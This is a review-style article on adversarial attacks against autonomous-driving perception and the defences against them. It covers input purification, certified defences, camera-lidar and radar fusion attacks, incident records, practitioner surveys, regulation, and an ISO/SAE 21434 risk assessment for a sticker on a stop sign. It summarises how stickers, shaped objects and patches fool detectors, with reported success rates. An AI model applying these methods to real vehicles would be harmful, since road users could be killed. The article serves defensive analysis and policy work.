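*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of cleaning adversarial disturbances from images. It tests them on estimating the distance to the car ahead with openpilot's model and on detecting stop signs with YOLOv8. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values. Randomization resizes or pads the image at random, or adds noise. The fourth method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the image without the disturbance.

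The table gives the average error, in metres, in the estimated distance to the car ahead when a strong version of PGD altered the image of that car. A positive error means the car seemed farther away than it was.

| Cleaning method | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | about 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 | 0.9 | about 20 ms |
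| Randomization | 5.0 | −21.3 | about 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | 1–2 s |

Blurring and rounding barely helped at close range, where an error is most dangerous. Randomization helped a lot there but made distant cars seem 21 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking. Randomization itself causes that error. When mild random noise replaced the attack, the average error at 60 to 80 metres was 0.1 metres without randomization and −24.2 metres with it. The diffusion model had the best balance, but it adds a delay of one to two seconds when only 50 milliseconds are available. Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks did about as well at close range, with an error of 5.8 metres and no added delay.

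The stop-sign results are weak evidence about the defences, because the strong attack hardly worked. It left the detector's mAP50 at 95.1, while random noise lowered it to 70.5. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the task was easy because the detector had only one class to find. But unless the noise was much stronger, a gradient attack should do more damage than noise, so this one may also have failed for technical reasons.

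All these tests used recorded video and photographs, and Chen, Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attacks. The tricks described above defeat defences like rounding and randomization. Diffusion cleaning is harder to attack, but in the tests on secret models, attacks prepared on one purifier transferred well to others.

Other cleaners look specifically for patches. Wu and colleagues describe one that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, one that looks for areas with unusually high entropy (a measure of disorder), and one that marks and removes suspicious regions. Each depends on patches looking different from the rest of the scene. An attacker who knows this can design a smooth or irregularly shaped patch, or cover so much of the sign that removing the patch removes the sign too.

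### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no allowed change to a particular input alters the model's prediction. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that a single counterexample would prove such a certificate wrong, whereas a claim of 70% robust accuracy already allows for failures, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute it.

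The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) put on a firm footing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, which must be above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

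R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p.

The formula holds because the distributions of noisy copies of an image and of its altered version overlap. If an attacker shifts the image by a length r, the winning label's probability can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) for any model. This bound stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

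If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and "stop sign" wins with probability 0.99, the certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. An attacker who changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by the full budget of 4/255 makes a change of length 6.1, about ten times the certified radius. Even turning a single pixel from white to black exceeds the radius, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of √3, or 1.73. The certificate therefore offers no guarantee against a sticker. A larger σ gives a larger radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

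Running time is a more immediate obstacle. The program has to estimate p from a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The small detector in Wu and colleagues' tests took about 15 milliseconds per frame on an in-car computer, so a car has time for three runs per frame. Even if all three agree, p could be as low as 10% at that level of confidence, which is too low for a certificate. Any certificate needs at least ten unanimous votes, which would take 150 milliseconds. A hundred votes would take 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 20 metres, and 100,000 would take 25 minutes. Running copies in parallel would shorten these times, but probably not by a factor of thousands on a computer that also has to drive the car.

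Smoothing could still be useful outside the car. A developer could compute certificates for a test set in a data centre and compare models by their average certified radius. But those certificates would apply to the smoothed model, not to a single run of the same network on the road.

### Certificates against patches

*IPG* (2025) lists three main kinds of patch defence: detection and removal, robust training, and certified defence. A patch certificate limits how much area an attacker may change but not how much the pixels in that area change, so it suits stickers much better than smoothing does.

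*PatchCleanser*, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers parts of the image with a set of masks chosen so that at least one mask completely covers any patch of the stated size, wherever it lies. The program classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels match, it returns that label. If some differ from the majority, it classifies each of those masked images again, adding each mask in turn. It returns a minority label only if all the second-round labels for that masked image match it. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

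The guarantee applies to any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks. For such an image, the mask that covers the patch always gives the correct label, because it leaves only unaltered pixels visible. If that label is in the minority, it passes the second round. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method.

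On ImageNet, the method kept 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. On a 76 cm stop sign, 2% of the area is a square about 10 cm wide. The guarantee does not cover graffiti-like stickers in several places or a poster over the whole sign.

With 36 masks and 15 milliseconds per run, the first round takes about half a second, and each answer that differs from the majority adds another half second. A small classifier that receives only the cropped sign would be much faster, but it would not help against a hiding attack, which prevents the detector from finding the sign to crop. *ObjectSeeker* (2023) extends masking to detectors. It covers the image on one side of a line, repeats this for many lines, and combines the objects found in the uncovered parts. This also requires many detector runs per frame.

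Both kinds of certificate cover one image at a time, and neither guarantees anything about braking. A car needs correct answers only often enough during an approach for its tracker to keep following the sign. Certifying every frame would therefore be more than the car needs, and researchers might find it easier to prove a weaker guarantee for the whole approach.

### When a second sensor helps

Redundant sensors protect a car to the extent that one attack can't make both fail. Suppose an attack hides an obstacle from the camera 90% of the time, and lidar misses such obstacles 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses the obstacle 0.9% of the time. But if the attack hides the obstacle from both sensors on the same occasions, the car misses it 90% of the time.

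The rule for combining sensors determines which attacks become easier. If either sensor can trigger braking, an attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle but only one to create a phantom obstacle. If both must agree, the reverse is true.

Some sensors can't check each other on certain tasks. Lidar and radar can detect a panel beside the road but are poor at reading its markings, so they add little protection against a sticker on a stop sign. A map is a better check on the sign because a sticker can't change it, but it doesn't show pedestrians or new roadworks. Radar works in the dark and in fog, but some materials, such as wood, hardly reflect it.

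Driving software can combine sensor data at different stages. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results. Many current models instead merge the features that a network computes from each sensor. This improves accuracy but lets a disturbance in the camera image affect everything computed afterwards. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and found that only a few examined fusion.

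### One object that fools camera and lidar

A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so lidar hardly registers it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape instead, which affects both sensors. They took a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and calculated how it would appear in the camera image and in the lidar data. They then moved points on its surface to make the combined system less likely to detect it. The result looked like a slightly worn or broken cone.

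The attack was white-box and targeted the fusion software in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. It succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. Objects designed for one fusion method fooled others about 75% of the time. The researchers also 3D-printed an object, and a lidar mounted on a car failed to detect it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, the attack succeeded 85% to 90% of the time.

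In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. This is system-level evidence that camera and lidar can fail completely even when used together, although the physical tests measured only detection. A car with a separate emergency brake might still stop, but Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes are imperfect and that a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

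In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked a camera detector and a camera-lidar detector without access to their parameters. A language model edited a text description of a pedestrian, an image generator turned the description into a 3D figure, and the program kept each edit that lowered the detectors' confidence. After 800 queries per scene, the figure evaded both detectors at once in 64% of cases, compared with 1% for figures generated without the attack. When the researchers placed the same figures in scenes from another dataset, they still evaded both detectors in 59% of cases.

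The researchers simulated the lidar data and did not build physical versions of the figures. The camera-lidar detector also missed 20% of the ordinary generated figures, so the rendering may have made the figures unusually hard to detect. The result is stronger evidence that an attacker could search for such objects without the model's parameters than that a physical version would evade detection.

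Radar may not solve the problem either. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together. Another attack used false lidar signals to defeat all eight perception algorithms tested, including ones that combined lidar with a camera.

### Attacking the camera alone

Fooling one sensor may be enough to defeat a system that combines several. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar models with printed patterns that affect only the camera. Patches on an object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar data still showed the object clearly. All six models were vulnerable, and detection of other objects barely changed.

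Patches on the road reduced the mean average precision of two models from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553, because any part of the image could affect these models' detections elsewhere. The precision of the other four models changed by less than 2%. A developer can therefore rule out some attacks by choosing a different fusion design, without giving up lidar or retraining on attacked images. For a partly physical test, the researchers photographed people holding a patch and combined the photographs with matching lidar data from an existing dataset. The pedestrians' scores fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

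Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, found more benefit from lidar. Patches that persisted across frames reduced a camera-only model's precision for cars to zero, while a related model that fused camera and lidar data still scored 0.20. The fused model's score fell to zero only when they also placed an adversarial object on the car to disturb the lidar. They don't report the fused model's score without an attack, but an undisturbed camera-only model scored 0.22, so lidar seems to have made up for most of the damage.

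The two studies used different models, but the difference between their attacks probably matters more. Cheng and colleagues optimised their patches against each fused model, so their attack was adaptive. Xie and colleagues describe their patch as the one they had designed for camera-only models. If they reused it without optimising it for the fused model, their result shows how lidar helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

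*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by disturbing either their camera or their radar input. Radar contributed much less than the camera in these tests. Strong vertical blur in the front camera lowered the detection precision of two models by about 25% and raised one depth model's average error from 2.0 to 10.4 metres. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered detection precision by only about 3% and raised the depth model's average error to 2.1 metres.

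The models resist radar attacks because they barely use the radar, which also means it can't correct them when the camera fails. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models estimate each sensor's current reliability and give less weight to any that disagrees with the others. An attacker could try to exploit that rule by making a healthy sensor look faulty. The camera disturbances were generic blurs and lens distortions, not optimised patterns, so mud on the lens might have a similar effect.

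### How close the tests came to a real car

The table shows the most realistic test of each defence and whether the attacker took the defence into account. It includes emergency braking from the simulations with openpilot.

| Defence | Most realistic test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| AD² attack detector | Recorded simulator images | No |
| Blurring, rounding, randomization, diffusion | Recorded drives and photographs of signs | None reported |
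| Randomized smoothing | Photograph datasets | Proof covers all changes within the radius |
| Masking against patches | Photograph datasets | Proof covers any single patch of the stated size |
| Camera and radar | Recorded drives | No |
| Camera and lidar | Complete driving software in a simulator | Yes |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | Driver-assistance software in a simulator | No |

None of these tests involved a complete physical vehicle driving under attack. Researchers have measured the effect of sign memory in production cars, but makers probably didn't add it for security. The GPS rules that kept simulated cars in their lanes also had a main purpose other than security.

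Camera-lidar fusion is the only defence in the table that was tested against an adaptive attack in complete driving software, and the car crashed every time. The detector and the cleaning methods have better results partly because their tests were easier. A carmaker that wants to rely on one of them could install it in a test car, give the attack team the defence's code, and check on a closed track whether the car still brakes in time.

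## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. It is hard to know how often anyone else attacks deployed models this way, because incident databases include only attacks that people notice and report, and practitioners who answer surveys can describe only what they know about their own systems.

### Incident databases and crash reports

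The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI failures. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of the database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion", the security term for getting past a model by changing its input, returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The keywords probably explain part of the low count, since a news story about a car that ran a stop sign would be unlikely to contain either term.

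The AI Incident Database's rules also exclude some security research. *Incident 159* concerns March 2019 work by Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which reported that crafted adversarial inputs and a wireless gamepad could both interfere with Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla questioned whether the attacks were practical. The editors later downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it didn't meet their criteria for an incident. Excluding such work is reasonable for a record of harm, but it means that a low incident count can't be used to judge how vulnerable cars are.

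MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. By these definitions, the sign patterns that fooled one production car on a parking roof are "demonstrated".

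MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogue had 33 case studies in October 2025. In the July 2026 edition, the case numbers run up to 67, and the newest case is an exercise by a Microsoft security team against an AI coding tool. None of the first eleven cases involves a vehicle. In eight of them, researchers or a security team found or exploited the weakness. Real attackers were behind the other three. Two of these attacks corrupted a model's training data, and only one, a tax fraud in China, used deceptive inputs against a finished model.

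*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews that fraud and three other ATLAS cases. In 2018, two fraudsters obtained high-definition photographs of other people and used an app to turn them into lifelike videos. They fed the videos to a face-recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera, which let them register a shell company under false identities and issue fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues call this a brute-force attack but still count it as a real case of evasion. In all four cases, the attackers could try as many inputs as they liked, and in two, leaked information about the model also helped them.

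Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. The reports describe circumstances such as speed, weather and damage, but a report could look much the same whether the car ran a stop sign because of a sticker or because of low sun. To attribute a crash to an adversarial example, an investigator would need the camera recording and a copy of the car's software. The investigator could then digitally remove the sticker and run the detector on both versions of the recording. If the detector found the sign only in the version without the sticker, the sticker probably caused the miss. This wouldn't prove that someone meant to fool the detector, because ordinary graffiti can also hide a sign from it.

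### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI-based systems and, if so, what had happened. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. The rest described data breaches or other ordinary security problems, or gave too little detail to classify.

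Three of the five described evasion. One reported that users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. The other two reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The survey therefore contains no confirmed attack on a vehicle. It also represents the car industry poorly, because the largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), and the researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities.

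Of the respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work, the largest number (11) argued that an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs. That may be true of a hospital's internal system, but anyone can put an object in front of a car's camera. Another seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. Among those who considered evasion relevant, six regarded it as a matter of ordinary errors, such as overfitting, rather than security. An engineer with that view who sees a car miss an altered sign may well record it as a perception bug.

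In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners from April to July 2023 what outsiders could access. About 25 of the respondents' companies (9.2%) were car makers or their suppliers. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

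The table compares the number of queries that these systems allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many (%) | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6 | – |
| No answer | 19.1 | – |

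Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do, since most of the attacks need a number of queries that few systems set as their limit. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. Summing the rows shows that 24.1% of the systems allow at least 1,000 queries, more than half of those known to allow any. The more important finding for developers is that over a third of the systems allow no queries, so an attacker would have to rely on adversarial examples that transfer from another model.

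These answers also depend on what a practitioner counts as access. An engineer at a car maker might truthfully say that outsiders can't query the sign detector, although any owner can hold signs in front of the camera and watch the dashboard. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their survey covers only the channels practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher. They didn't analyse particular applications, so the results don't show whether car companies differ from the rest.

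### The case that real attackers use simpler means

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology and security companies, argue that attackers rarely need the methods that researchers study. Their case studies come from outside driving. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, had questioned on economic grounds in 2022 why adversarial examples should get priority when many existing attacks already get past detection.

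The most direct evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and passed 9,174 that it was unsure about to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other images on 20. Anyone could make such changes in an image editor. The researchers saw no sign that the phishers had computed gradients, but they concede that it is extremely difficult to prove how someone made a given page.

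The sample could have missed sophisticated attacks because it came from pages that the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who optimises a page against a good surrogate model aims to make the detector confident that the page is harmless. If the attack works, analysts never review the page. The sample is therefore better evidence that crude methods are common than that sophisticated ones are absent.

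The argument also relies on a narrow definition of "adversarial example". A logo blurred to fool a detector counts as one if people can still recognise it, whether or not anyone used a gradient. A car maker that tests its sign detector only against gradient-based patterns could miss cruder alterations, such as tape on a sign, that a vandal would try first.

A second case study shows how much effort evasion takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors but looked the same. The contestants couldn't inspect the detectors, but received a probability for each page they submitted. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team had planned to copy the detectors with surrogate models, but switched to altering the pages' code by hand to save queries. Its two members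 finished on the last day, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with almost twice as many queries. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The results also suggest that secrecy offers little protection, since experts evaded every detector without access to its parameters.

Real systems can be harder to beat than a single detector. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before a model classifies the content. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which check caught them, so it's hard for them to learn from the attempt. A car's tracker, map and additional sensors can have a similar effect. But Facebook can ban an account after a failed attempt, whereas a car maker usually won't hear about a sticker that failed to fool its car.

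In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco also immobilised driverless taxis simply by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars did not move until someone removed the cones. The cone is not an adversarial example, because the software correctly detects an object on the bonnet. The activists exploited the software's cautious design and the absence of a driver who could remove the cone. Apruzzese and colleagues interpret the earlier attacks with projected "phantom" pedestrians similarly. In their view, the software responded correctly to what looked like a person, and the attacks succeeded because developers had given human silhouettes priority.

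A more robust model wouldn't have helped against the cones. Developers would have had to change how the car responds to an obstruction, or how quickly staff can reach it. If most interference takes this form, adversarial training addresses only a small part of the problem. But a cone stops an empty taxi, while a stop sign altered so that the model misses it could send a moving one through a junction. An easy way to cause a nuisance is only a partial substitute for an attack meant to cause a crash. The obvious simple alternative for causing a crash is to remove the sign, which also endangers human drivers.

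### A car wrap against surveillance cameras

Some people use optimised patterns outside the laboratory. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris, wrapped in a computer-generated pattern, past a camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera was made by Flock, whose cameras read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the camera recorded the Yaris but failed to classify it as a car. Swearingen had spent about a year on the project and run around 31 million tests beforehand.

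That was a single public demonstration, and a video by the car channel Donut Media showed how limited the success was. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and the pattern sometimes seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

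The test targeted a surveillance camera, not a driving system, so it isn't evidence that a self-driving car would fail to see the Yaris. It does show that people may have reasons other than attacking a car to put adversarial patterns on the road. If such wraps became popular, other vehicles' cameras would encounter them in traffic. The printed camouflage on a full-size Audi hid it from several perception models in many test samples, which suggests that privacy wraps could also affect driving systems, although the Audi's pattern was optimised against driving models. A car maker could check this by including privacy wraps in its ordinary tests. Lidar and radar would probably be much less affected than cameras.

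### How much the lack of reports proves

Reported attacks may be scarce because attacks are rare, since preparing one takes effort and can attract attention. Eykholt and colleagues tested how easily this preparation can be detected. A query attack needed an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 72 to fool an adversarially trained one. They then added a program that compared each input with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if any was too similar. It caught the attacker before the attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials on the ordinary network and 87 of 100 on the adversarially trained one. Attackers who inserted more than 35 rounds of unrelated images between attempts succeeded almost every time, but they needed many more queries and had to guess how many inputs the program stored.

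This is a good argument for monitoring an online service. But monitoring, like limits on queries, can't stop owners from practising on their own cars, and it doesn't cover an attacker who copies a pattern someone else has developed.

The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody recognises them. A driver who notices that the car has missed a stop sign will normally just brake, and even a large fleet produces informative records only if someone investigates the errors. UC Irvine (2025) quoted the computer scientist Alfred Chen as saying that Waymo was providing more than 150,000 driverless rides a week and that millions of Teslas had Autopilot. The argument that automated driving is too uncommon to attract attackers is therefore no longer convincing, though driverless taxis still operate in far fewer places than driver-assistance systems do.

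How much a clean record reveals about the true rate of attacks depends on how many attacks staff would recognise. Suppose an operator provides 150,000 rides a week for a year, or 7.8 million in total, and records no attacks. If its staff would recognise every attack, the true rate is probably below one in 2.6 million rides (at 95% confidence), or about three attacks a year. If they would recognise only one attack in a hundred, the true rate could be as high as one in 26,000 rides, or about 300 attacks a year.

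Even a reliable count of past attacks would predict future ones poorly, because the rate could jump if someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car. Preparing such a pattern may take a specialist a year, as it did for the Yaris, but anyone could then print a copy in minutes.

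## Legal duties, standards and formal risk assessment

Developers can't use incident records to predict how often attacks will happen, but laws and standards already require many of them to prepare for attacks. The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial examples most explicitly, but it barely applies to cars. The rules that bind car makers are more general.

### The EU AI Act and its exemption for vehicles

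Article 15 of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their life. It suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, to handle errors, faults and inconsistencies. The provider's security measures must also, "where appropriate", prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, which the article calls adversarial examples.

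*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. Under the Act, a sign covered in snow is a matter of robustness, while a sign with an adversarial sticker is a matter of cybersecurity. A provider who tests only with snow, glare and dirt has therefore met only the robustness duty.

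Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act exempts products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I from nearly all of its high-risk requirements, and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* page lists the two main EU regulations on approving motor vehicles in that section. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this exemption.

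The article can still influence cars indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed vehicle-safety rules for AI that serves as a safety component. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not car makers. It may not cover sign recognition that only shows the driver an icon, because the amended Act doesn't count AI used solely for user assistance as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

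For other safety-critical systems, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly delays the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road-traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B, so Article 15 will no longer apply directly to most industrial robots.

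One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management. Providers therefore have no recognised standard on how to test for adversarial examples.

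### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

Car makers in Europe and many other countries have to comply with the vehicle cybersecurity rules in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The current version dates from 10 January 2025.

Approval has two stages. An authority first certifies the maker's system for managing cybersecurity, for at most three years at a time. For each vehicle type, the maker must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the maker rated high. It must refuse approval if the maker ignored any threat on the regulation's list.

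Most of that list concerns servers, wireless messages, software updates and the car's internal network. Industry practice is most mature in these areas, whereas Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe attacks on vision models as a newer class of weakness. One entry covers interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". Another covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a stop sign is similar because it also leaves the electronics intact and changes what the sensor measures.

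The regulation requires a maker to assess "any other relevant risk" and the vehicle's interactions with external systems. A maker might object that attacks using road signs fall outside the regulation, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, which road signs are not. But researchers have made a production car fail to detect a stop sign, so it would be hard to argue that the risk is irrelevant. The maker could still conclude that the risk is small and do little about it.

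After approval, the maker must monitor vehicles in use, keep data that allow experts to analyse attacks, and report at least once a year on whether its protections still work.

### Rules for driverless vehicles, and the US and China

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must operate a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also monitor its performance on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance metric.

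The first global rules for self-driving cars were not yet in force at the start of December 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects them to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the older treaty, they become a regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185. According to the United Nations (2026), the regulation will bind every party to that treaty unless the party opts out.

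The United States and China backed the rules, but both countries belong only to the second treaty, which requires countries that voted for a rule to consider it in their own rule-making but not to adopt it. A driverless taxi in San Francisco or Wuhan therefore doesn't need a UN safety case unless national law changes.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which requires a test with adversarial examples. NHTSA's voluntary cybersecurity guidance from 2022 does advise manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections in machine-learning models. China's binding cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It resembles Regulation 155 but also specifies tests, mainly of external connections, communications, software updates and data.

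### What the engineering standards add

The laws leave the method largely to the developer, who can take it from voluntary standards. One such standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. It requires developers to analyse threats and treat the resulting risks throughout a vehicle's life, but has no separate procedure for adversarial examples. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto this standard.

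ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for instance because a camera performs badly in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Graffiti that happens to hide a sign from the detector therefore falls under ISO 21448, while a sticker designed to do the same falls under ISO/SAE 21434. Two teams may end up testing the same detector for almost the same failure, and a company would benefit from having them share results.

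ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, which can include robustness to changed inputs, and support them with evidence from data, training and tests. ISO/SAE 21434 remains the main standard for analysing attackers. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It calls for a security plan but leaves the plan's technical content to other standards.

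In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST warns that existing defences are mostly empirical and limited, and that machine learning lacks the kind of security proofs that cryptography relies on. It also notes that the best-supported defences against altered inputs reduce accuracy or need a lot of computation. A developer who follows NIST's guidance therefore has to plan for attacks that get past the defences.

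None of these laws and standards sets a minimum robust accuracy or a maximum attack success rate. They use terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "unreasonable risk", so the developer has to justify a figure. A universal threshold would be hard to defend, because a detector with 60% robust accuracy might be adequate in a car that also has a map of stop signs but dangerous in one that relies on the camera alone. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for robustness, so more specific figures may follow.

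### A risk assessment for a sticker on a stop sign

The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 can be applied to a driverless car that detects stop signs only with its camera. The points and risk matrix below come from the standard's annexes, which offer them as examples, so companies may use their own. The sticker's scores are rough estimates.

The analyst first identifies an asset and how an attack could compromise it. Here the asset is the detector's list of signs, and the concern is its integrity. In the damage scenario, a stop sign is missing from the list, so the car enters a junction at 30 mph and another vehicle hits it from the side.

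The analyst then rates the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A side collision can kill, so the safety impact is severe. The privacy impact is negligible, but that does not offset the severe safety impact.

The next step is to describe the threat scenario and the attack paths that could lead to it. In this scenario, someone puts a sticker on the sign to hide it from the detector. An attacker could design the sticker on a public model and hope that it also works on the car's detector. A better-equipped group could extract the detector's parameters from a car and run a white-box attack. Once somebody has published a pattern that works on this car, anyone could print it.

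The analyst rates the feasibility of each path by adding up points for the effort it requires. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

| Factor | Sticker designed on a public model | Parameters extracted from a car | Published pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 | Layperson: 0 |
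| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
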